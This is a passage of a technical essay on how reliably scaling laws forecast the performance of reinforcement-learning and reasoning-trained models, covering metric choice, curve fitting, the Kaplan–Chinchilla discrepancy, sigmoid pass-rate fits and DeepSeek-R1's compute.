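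Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws probably do not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment. Their evidence is one reversal in one of two games, and the broader trend held despite it. But an agent that chooses its own experience has a clearer reason to drop one skill for another in this way than a language model learning from a fixed body of text has. Paradigms that learn by acting should therefore show more of these irregularities than the systems on which researchers established scaling laws.

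### Choosing the scale variable

For ordinary language models, training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it reflects the main resources used fairly well. An agent also has to act in an environment, and running the environment may take more resources than running the network. Hilton and colleagues account for this by treating total resource use as proportional to (N + N_e)E, where N is the size of the network, E is the number of environment steps, and N_e is the size of a network that would take as many resources to run as one environment step. Environment steps are a better scale variable for a robot that has to practice in the real world, while FLOP is better for an agent in a fast simulator. Zheng and colleagues' record in Craftax took 135 billion frames of play, against 4 billion for the previous best, so it is less impressive as an example of learning from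 limited experience.

Value-based reinforcement learning makes the problem especially clear, because developers can trade data for compute. These agents store their experience and train on it repeatedly. Rybkin and colleagues studied the updates-to-data ratio, σ, which is the number of training updates per step of new experience. They found that the amount of data needed to reach a chosen score J follows

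D_J(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is the least data the agent needs to reach a given score, however often it reuses that data. Raising σ reduces the data needed but, beyond some point, increases the compute. The compute required for a given score therefore depends on the price of data relative to compute. Rybkin and colleagues combined the two into a budget, F = C + δD, where C is compute, D is data and δ is that relative price.

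On 12 simulated control tasks, fits to small budgets predicted the best σ at larger budgets well. Fu and colleagues added model size to the formula. Averaged over four tasks, their predictions of the data needed were off by 10.0% for settings used in the fit, 14.9% for settings in between, and 18.0% for settings outside the fitted range. These are useful forecasts of how to spend a budget, but both teams avoided extrapolating the score itself because it may not be smooth. Fu and colleagues write that this makes a general law impossible. These laws therefore share the main weakness of intrinsic performance.

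Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to language models also have to choose how to measure compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, define sampling compute as the number of problems per batch, times the number of attempts (rollouts) at each problem, times the number of training updates. They count rollouts instead of tokens because nobody can reliably predict how long the model's answers will be. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses FLOP and notes that earlier work often used training steps or elapsed time. Because studies use different measures, it is difficult to put their results on one curve.

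Even an agreed measure of compute can leave out how the training data is divided, which also affects performance. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs that trained the same language model as a tool-using agent. The runs used the same number of tokens and the same FLOP but divided the data differently among environments, tasks and repeated attempts. Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points. In one set of experiments, the scaling exponent was 0.41 for the number of distinct environments, 0.26 for the number of tasks, and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same task. A forecast based on FLOP alone would miss the effect of building many more environments.

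Compute used after training also matters. In Jones's Hex experiments, an agent could search more or fewer moves ahead during play, and a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search. The slope of 500 Elo points applies to a fixed amount of search. If users later run such an agent with much more search than its developers assumed, it could be considerably stronger than forecast.

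### Choosing after seeing the data

Because there are many reasonable metrics and scale variables, a researcher can try several and report the one that gives the straightest line, which makes a good fit less informative. Suppose a researcher tries five metrics, and each has a 20% chance of looking straight over the small runs but failing later. If these chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will mislead in this way.

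The problem is worse with complete freedom to choose the metric, because any steadily rising curve can be made straight by rescaling its vertical axis. Intrinsic performance is such a rescaling. Hilton and colleagues are open about this and do not use it to forecast scores, but someone with a less transparent metric could straighten a curve in the same way without noticing.

Metrics can diverge most when success is rare, as it often will be in the first small runs of a new paradigm. If an agent's success rate rises from 1% to 2%, it has gained one percentage point, but its ratio of failures to successes, the metric that worked for CoinRun, has roughly halved. The negative logarithm of the success rate, which He and colleagues use as a substitute for loss, has fallen by only 15%, so the same two runs could support quite different forecasts depending on the metric.

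Measured gains and the reliability of forecasts also depend on the choice of test. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved performance on mathematics problems of varying difficulty but had negligible benefits in other fields. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. A developer who published only the mathematics curve would make the system look more predictable than it is.

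The studies above involve some choices of this kind, mostly disclosed and sensible. Jones tried several types of curve, and also found that the slope for Hex rose from 510 to 600 Elo points when agents played only a top-rated opponent instead of each other. Hilton and colleagues left out early CoinRun data when fitting the failure ratio. For Dota 2, they considered adding a constant for the highest attainable rating but doubted they had enough data to justify it. Zheng and colleagues excluded the 10¹⁴ FLOP runs from their Craftax laws for learning rate and batch size after seeing that model size behaved irregularly at that budget. A forecaster who had not yet done the larger runs might not have known to exclude it.

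Zheng and colleagues' use of Elo is easier to defend, because Jones had already found, as had Neumann and Gros, that Elo scales smoothly in board games, and because Zheng's team tested it on larger runs. Developers of a new paradigm may have no such precedent. They could reduce the problem by announcing their metric, scale variable and test before the large run, as Marin did with its language-model forecast. If they can't settle on a metric from small runs alone, they will need one larger run to choose it and a still larger one to test the forecast. If each step were tenfold, the final run would be a hundred times larger than the small runs, and the paradigm would be that much closer to dangerous scale before they had a forecast they could trust.

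## Which curve to fit, and how far it can be extended

Once researchers have a metric and a scale variable, they need a formula for the curve. Several formulas often fit the measured runs about equally well but predict different results for larger runs. Choosing a formula therefore means assuming something about scales nobody has measured.

### Four kinds of curve

In this table, L is a loss, which falls with compute C, and R is a score such as a pass rate, which rises.

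| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | L = E + aC^(-b) | Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the excess loss |
| Log-linear | R = R₀ + k log(C/C₀) | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, without limit |
| Sigmoid | R = R₀ + (A - R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) | Gains slow down and stop at a ceiling, A |
| Broken power law | A power law whose slope changes at one or more points | The slope after the last known change continues |

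The straight Elo lines for Starpilot and Craftax were log-linear. A pass rate cannot follow a log-linear curve indefinitely, because it cannot exceed 100%. If a system starts at 40% and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, the formula gives 100% after six increases and 110% after seven. A log-linear curve may still be a good approximation over a shorter range.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the most flexible of the four. With a single break, their formula is

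y = a + bx^(-c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁f)

Here x is the scale variable and d is the position of the break. The slope is c₀ well below d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. Unlike a simple power law, this curve can change direction, as test error sometimes does when it rises for a while before falling again. Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones on existing benchmark data. It gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks.

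The drawback is that the formula needs six constants for even one break, and with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. It also cannot locate a break beyond the data. The team trained transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when they included runs with at least 720 examples.

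In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several variables at once, such as model size, data and learning rate, and added terms for overfitting. They report considerably better extrapolations than with earlier formulas. But the new formula has many more constants, which researchers could not estimate reliably from only a dozen runs of a new kind of system.

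### How the first scaling laws went wrong

Researchers have made serious fitting errors even without a change of paradigm. The best-known case concerns how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.50 in a study usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained. With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's exponent implies a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's implies increasing both tenfold.

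Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. This wasted compute, as Chinchilla showed by outperforming larger models that had used a similar amount. Zheng and colleagues point out that both teams fitted their laws to explain the runs they had and did not validate the predictions at larger scales.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how the teams counted parameters. Some of a language model's parameters, the embeddings, only convert tokens into the lists of numbers that the rest of the network works with. Kaplan and colleagues left these out. Using the model designs from the Chinchilla study, Pearce and Song estimated that

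total parameters = N + 47,491 N^(1/3)

where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. By this formula, embeddings make up about 83% of the total when N is one million, half when it is ten million, and less than 5% when it is one billion. Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, so the omission distorted their small models far more than their large ones. Over that range, the best N does not follow a power law in compute. A power law fitted there anyway gets an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Pearce and Song also trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

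Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found further causes. They approximately reproduced the original set-up and then changed it step by step, in a project of more than 900 training runs. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Change to the set-up | Fitted exponent | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
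| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The last step used a constant learning rate after warmup. The first exponent is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues reached that figure by adjusting an initial estimate of 0.88. All five fits have an R² close to 1, which would mean the curve fits the points perfectly. Yet if the first and last fits gave the same best model size at some level of compute, they would differ tenfold at a thousand times that level.

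Most of these mistakes affected small runs more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate gradually rises, and it was so long that the small models needed extra data just to get through it. Such an error changes the slope of the fitted line without making the points look scattered. Early runs of a new paradigm are especially prone to such errors, because nobody yet knows which settings have to change with size.

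The two explanations do not fully agree. Pearce and Song found that changing the training schedule had only a small effect on the exponent. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the compute count accounted for 0.13 of the 0.34 total drop, and warmup and tuning for most of the rest.

Henighan and colleagues also left embeddings out of their laws for images and video, which may be another reason they found an exponent near 0.7 in every field. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adjusts those laws to include embeddings. The corrected law also had to be revised when researchers at Epoch AI fixed the procedure used to fit the Chinchilla data. This raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and the exponent implied by the fitted formula from 0.46 to 0.51.

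### Runs that cannot separate two causes

A forecast can also fail because the small runs were too similar to each other. The Chinchilla formula has one term for parameters N and another for training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Many teams choose a fixed ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, and scale model size and training data together. The parameter and data terms of the loss then shrink almost in step, so these runs make it hard to estimate how much each term contributes. Suppose α and β are both 0.3. At 20 tokens per parameter, A = 400 and B = 400 give the same loss at every model size as A = 200 and B = 891. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts 26% more excess loss than the second.

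Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) studied how the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in an experiment affects scaling-law extrapolation, using mathematical analysis and tests on about 1,900 small language models (*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*). When parameters and training data varied more independently of each other, the fitted curves predicted held-out results better in 97.3% of comparisons. The team also checked 24 published studies against a criterion for how widely the ratio should vary, and 13 failed. Most of the failures were mild, meaning the fit was still usable but the split between parameters and data was uncertain.

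Outsiders often cannot check for such problems. In Li and colleagues' survey of 51 papers, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute, and only 28 described how they fitted their curves. Some laws were fitted to as few as four data points.

### The sigmoid in reinforcement learning

Developers now train many language models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful kinds of answers more likely. The natural metric is the pass rate, which cannot exceed 1, so a curve with a ceiling is a reasonable choice.

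The largest open study of this kind is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) comparing training recipes and fitted this curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A - R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C, the scale variable, is compute in GPU-hours, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

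The team first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in two long runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and continued to 45,000. In both runs, the later results followed the extrapolated curve closely. Three shorter runs of the same recipe gave values of A within 0.015 of each other, and the team suggests an error margin of 0.02.

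An ordinary power law did much worse than the sigmoid on the 8-billion-parameter run. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become almost identical at high compute, but the power law cannot represent the slow start, so including those early points distorts its estimate of the ceiling.

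These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate by factors of only 2 and about 2.8, compared with at least 10,000 for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. The fitted points also came from the early part of the same run, with the model and the training data fixed. The curve does not predict how a larger model would perform. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that the score after reinforcement learning also depends on the base model's pretraining loss.

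The fitted constants suggest that the tests were easier than the ratios alone imply. By those constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The mixture-of-experts model went from about 90% to 98%. Both forecasts therefore covered the nearly flat end of the curve. Early warning requires forecasting from the steep part, where the ceiling is much harder to estimate.

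The team also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of its fits, because the pass rate rises quickly before settling into the sigmoid. It chose this cutoff by trial and error. The cutoff made no difference to the ceiling in the 8-billion-parameter run, but it mattered more for less stable recipes.

Some recipes never reached a predictable ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one based on DeepSeek's published method did so after about 6,000. In both cases, too many of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A sigmoid can only rise and level off, so one fitted to the stable part of such a run would not predict the decline. The team describes stable recipes as predictable, but a developer with a new recipe may not know whether it is stable until a long run has finished.

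Even the ceiling, A, can depend on a small engineering detail. In one early comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when it was trained with the rest of ScaleRL. A forecast ceiling therefore applies to a particular training recipe, and a better recipe may exceed it.

### Curves that agree early and part later

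The early part of a sigmoid reveals little about its ceiling. In the invented example below, both curves have R₀ = 0 and B = 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with A = 0.6, C_mid = 10,000 | Pass rate with A = 0.9, C_mid = 15,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.353 |
| 20,000 | 0.400 | 0.507 |
| 100,000 | 0.545 | 0.779 |

At 2,000 GPU-hours the curves differ by only 0.003. With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, random error in a pass rate of 0.10 would be between about 0.002 and 0.009, depending on how much the attempts at one problem resemble each other. A forecaster could not reliably tell the curves apart, yet one system eventually solves 55% of the problems and the other 78%. At 10,000 GPU-hours the gap is 0.05, which is easy to measure, but the developer has used five times as much compute.

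The same difficulty arises in real runs when researchers compare different formulas. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fits both a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When the team continued training to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone followed the log-linear curve more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. The paper also derives both formulas as approximations to the same simplified model of training, each accurate over a limited range. A good sigmoid fit is therefore weak evidence that performance is approaching a ceiling.

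A recipe that leads early can also end up behind. Khatri and colleagues compared batch sizes of 512 and 2,048. According to the fitted curves, the small-batch run had made about 73% of its eventual gain by 5,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run only about 21%. But the small-batch run had the lower ceiling, 0.605 compared with 0.645. Allowing longer answers also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. A laboratory that chose recipes by their scores in short runs would often choose the wrong one. Fitted curves can help, but only if the runs are long enough to determine the ceilings.

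### How to divide the compute

Cheng and colleagues' *IsoCompute Playbook* studies the same kind of reversal. It uses experiments on three base models, totalling about 120,000 GPU-hours, to find how best to divide a given amount of sampling compute among problems, attempts at each problem and training updates.

With few attempts per problem, performance rose quickly and then levelled off, while with more attempts it rose more slowly but for longer. The best number of attempts therefore grew with the budget, up to a point. On one set of fairly easy problems it stopped growing at about 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. On hard problems it levelled off earlier, because many extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved and so could not learn from.

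These rules help developers plan a run, but they do not predict its final score. They also depend on the set-up, since the levelling-off point varied with the base model, the difficulty of the problems and the size of the training set. When the team reduced one training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts peaked at 256. On hard problems with a fixed batch size, the best number of attempts did not rise steadily with the length of training.

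The general pattern appeared only after the team had found settings that kept training stable. Two standard techniques, one for controlling how much the model explores and one for controlling how far it drifts from its starting point, helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones. Researchers would have to find stable settings again for a new kind of system before they could trust its scaling curves.

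Khatri and colleagues found that their curves hardly changed when they divided a fixed batch differently between problems and attempts. But they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem, while Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048. Khatri and colleagues suggested that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. As with the early mixture-of-experts laws, a variable that seems unimportant over a narrow range may matter a great deal outside it.

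### How far forecasts have reached

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) tested a much larger extrapolation ratio in particle physics. They trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 results from runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The loss forecasts were all within 0.7% of the measured values.

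That percentage makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because the loss changed so slowly. From the smallest of the five models to the largest, it fell by 3.5%, from 0.7859 to 0.7583. The law predicted a drop of 0.024 rather than the actual 0.028, so it underestimated the improvement by about 13%. The team also could not determine the loss floor, which might be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. That uncertainty hardly affected forecasts at 113 times the compute, but it would matter more at much larger ratios.

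The study also clearly shows that fitting a new scaling law can work where reusing an existing one would have failed. The usual rule for language models would suggest about 50 million parameters for this dataset, but under the new law the best size was 100,000 or fewer. That figure is an extrapolation below the smallest model in the study, though the resulting uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

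| Forecast | Extrapolation ratio | Source of the fitted points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 | Smaller models | Highly accurate |
| Marin, language-model loss | 300 | Smaller models | Within 0.2% |
| Uslu and colleagues, jet-classification loss | 113 | Smaller models | Within 0.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Elo in two games | 100 | Runs with less compute | About 80 points too high |
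| Khatri and colleagues, pass rate | 2 and 2.8 | Earlier part of the same run | Close match |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, benchmark scores | Nearly 2 | Earlier part of the same run | Best formula differed between runs |

The errors cannot be compared directly because the metrics differ, but the successful forecasts that extrapolate furthest all predict the loss of transformers trained on a fixed dataset. For pass rates after reinforcement learning, the tests here extend to less than three times the compute used to fit the curve.

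Small errors in the slope matter more the further a curve is extended. Suppose a power law's true exponent is 0.10 but the fit gives 0.09, and the floor is known. The system will reach the performance forecast for twice the compute at about 1.9 times the compute, a negligible difference. But it will reach the performance forecast for 10,000 times the compute at only about 4,000 times.

However, the difficulty of a forecast does not depend on the extrapolation ratio alone. GPT-4's loss was predictable over four orders of magnitude because the slope stayed nearly constant. In the four-digit addition task, someone with runs of up to 400 examples could not have forecast the result at 800, an extrapolation ratio of only 2.

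## Methods built on large pretrained models

Marin and Ant Group could test their forecasts because they could train small versions of the same system from scratch. This is much harder for a method that starts from a large base model. The best-documented example is reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a pretrained language model to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can shorten the reinforcement learning, but they still need the base model, which may have taken millions of GPU-hours to train. If they use a small base model, the method may not work at all.

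### When successes are too rare to reward

Khatri and colleagues point out that a problem contributes nothing to reasoning training if all of the model's attempts at it get the same reward. This happens when the model always fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 - (1 - p)^n

With 16 attempts per problem, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one success |
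|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |

Khatri and colleagues' standard batch was 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 0.16% of problems would give any signal, and about 93% of batches would contain no success. The model would need about 6,900 attempts at a problem to have an even chance of solving it at least once.

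A steady improvement in the base model can therefore look like a sudden change in what reinforcement learning achieves. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute moves a model down one row of the table. Reinforcement learning would do almost nothing for the two smallest models but would work well on the largest, so someone who had tried it only on the two smallest would have no curve to fit.

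A forecaster could instead measure the base models' success rates without any reinforcement learning. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, which is enough for a rough estimate. Repeating this at several model sizes might show when reinforcement learning will start to work, but not how much it will improve the models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a failure of this kind while developing its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The method later worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and the developers recommend that other researchers test it on sufficiently large models.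 The small models also repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, so a lack of rewards may only partly explain the failure.

But there is no fixed size below which the method fails. DeepSeek separately trained another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the work, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi at 56.4%. The outcome evidently depends on the base model's pretraining and the training recipe as well as on size.

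*DAPO* (2025) shows how much the training recipe can matter. It raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's AIME score from near 0% to 50%, while a plain version of the same algorithm reached only 30%. The model learned despite starting near zero, presumably because it could already solve some of the training problems. When rewards are too rare, developers can often start with easier problems, provided that easier problems of the right kind exist.

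Small runs can also give false positives. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several published methods for improving a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Most gave no meaningful gain, including one whose developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15%. Scores on a test as short as AIME, which has 30 problems a year, are very noisy. If a model solves 30% of the problems with one attempt at each, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

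Small models can acquire reasoning skills more easily through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with R1. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone. However, distillation cannot provide an early forecast, because the large reasoning model has to exist first.

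### How little compute reasoning training can take

Published estimates of the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning vary widely:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Relative to pretraining | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues, from DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% | Epoch AI, partly from the number of tokens generated |
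| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from the number of tokens generated |

Reinforcement learning accounted for about 3.6% of the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and about 17% in R1. The figures differ partly because R1-Zero is the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, while R1 went through a longer process with several stages. The figures also use different units, GPU-hours for R1-Zero and FLOP for R1.

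These differences do not explain most of the gap. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating training examples. The 3.75% figure implies about 2.67 million GPU-hours of pretraining, so reinforcement learning for both models used only about 5.3% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The research group Epoch AI used an outside estimate that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. DeepSeek puts the total cost of R1-Zero, R1 and creating the training examples at $294,000.

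The outside estimate is probably too high. If the reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, each processor did nearly four times as many operations per hour as in pretraining. This is unlikely, because generating long answers usually uses the hardware less efficiently.

The figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning are low for another reason. Before reinforcement learning, their developers fine-tuned them on the outputs of other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini respectively. The developers of those earlier models had already done part of the work, so the share is a poor guide to what it would take to develop reasoning for the first time.

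None of the figures includes the research that led to the final run. Epoch AI warns that finding suitable problems and rewards may require many parallel experiments, which could take far more compute than the run itself. DeepSeek's totals exclude its trials with smaller models, which ran on a different type of processor.

Total training compute is a poor scale variable for reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, because the added stage is small. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base model as R1-Zero, scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME. R1-Zero scored 77.9% after reinforcement learning that added less than 4% to the GPU-hours of pretraining. The difference would look like a vertical jump on a plot against total compute. A forecaster has to plot reinforcement-learning compute on its own axis and treat the base model as a separate variable.

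DeepSeek first tried the method on a model of about 30 billion parameters, and the promising results gave the developers the confidence to scale up to 660 billion. This was a useful check, but one smaller model is not enough to fit a scaling curve. The trial also needed a base model that few research groups could afford to pretrain themselves.

### Reinforcement learning at seven base-model sizes

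*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes a more systematic attempt to fit a law across base models. Zelin Tan's team used the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and shares one architecture. They fine-tuned 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, starting with the easier ones, and repeated each configuration three times. Their performance metric was the share of 500 held-out problems that a model failed to solve, which they called the test loss, L. They fitted

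log L = -k(N) log X + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where N is the number of parameters and X is either the compute or the amount of data used in reinforcement learning. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns, and E(N) sets the height of the line. Larger models learn more efficiently, but k(N) levels off towards K_max, reaching half of it when N equals N₀.

The gains in efficiency began to fade beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because a smaller model can take more training steps. This comparison leaves out pretraining, which takes much more compute for the larger model.

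To test the law out of sample, the team fitted it to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction closely matched the measured slope. But the 72-billion-parameter model is only 2.25 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the curve was already flattening. If N₀ were 10 billion (an invented figure), the slope would be 76% of its maximum at 32 billion parameters and 88% at 72 billion, so a forecast of no change between the two sizes would be only about 13% too low.

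The forecast also covered only the slope. Predicting a score requires E(N) as well, and the law does not include how E(N) changes with model size. A forecaster might get E(N) by measuring the new base model before reinforcement learning, but only after obtaining that model.

The team then repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted the results with an R² above 0.99, but the largest Llama model solved about 50% of the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. As with architectures and games, the formula carried over to a new model family, but its constants had to be measured again.

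The straight lines probably hold for only part of the training, since they don't level off before a perfect score. The small models also had an easier task than in DeepSeek's early experiments, because the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles, which were not part of the training, and a forecaster who tested only the small models would have missed this decline.

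### Using other people's base models

The Qwen and Llama experiments required no pretraining because both families are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and include models of several sizes. The main drawback is that researchers can't test sizes beyond the largest published model, and the leading laboratories' own base models may respond differently. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. They leave laws that cover pretraining compute and model size to future work.

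Results from newer base models can also misrepresent how predictable a method was when it first appeared. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for its additional experiment because that model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included outputs from reasoning models. Later pretraining data may well include them, so a small base model from 2025 might respond to reasoning training in a way that a similar model from 2023 would not have. For a new paradigm, the only base models available would be ones pretrained without its outputs.

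In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which are fitted to the benchmark results of about 100 public models and require no new training. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a single curve of performance against compute would fit poorly. The researchers instead reduced each model's results to a few general measures of capability and related these to compute separately for each family. They then used a sigmoid to predict performance on more complex tasks, including how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

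This approach suits methods that need no further training, such as a new way of prompting. Developers can try such a method on dozens of public models and see how its benefit changes with capability. The approach is much less useful for a method that needs its own training stage, because at first there are no public models trained that way to compare.

### One law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

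A more ambitious remedy is to vary the base model and the reinforcement learning together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this with chess, where even small models can learn something useful. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

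They measured 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and fitted

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T)(log₁₀ C_RL - log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. L_pt is the base model's pretraining loss, N its parameter count and T the number of tokens it was pretrained on. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at the reference level, and g gives the gain for each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

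The pretraining loss closely predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Surprisingly, the loss predicted the score after long reinforcement learning better than the score before it. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. When the researchers left out one run at a time, the law predicted the missing run well if they supplied the base model's actual pretraining loss.

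This helps method transfer because scaling laws forecast pretraining loss better than they forecast anything else. A developer could in principle forecast the loss of a base model that has not been trained yet, then use the joint law to forecast its score after reinforcement learning. The researchers did this for models up to 2 billion parameters and total budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP. They estimated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. These are predictions for training recipes they did not run.

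However, the law applies once a base model already succeeds fairly often, and it does not forecast when that will happen for a harder task. The researchers fitted it only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because stronger models were close to solving all the easy ones and no model solved many of the hardest. Reinforcement learning also improved weakly pretrained models only slightly.

On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had rarely chosen before. The researchers counted a move as rare if its probability was below 5%, but a move just under that threshold would still turn up at least once in 16 attempts about 56% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about successes as rare as 1 in 10,000.

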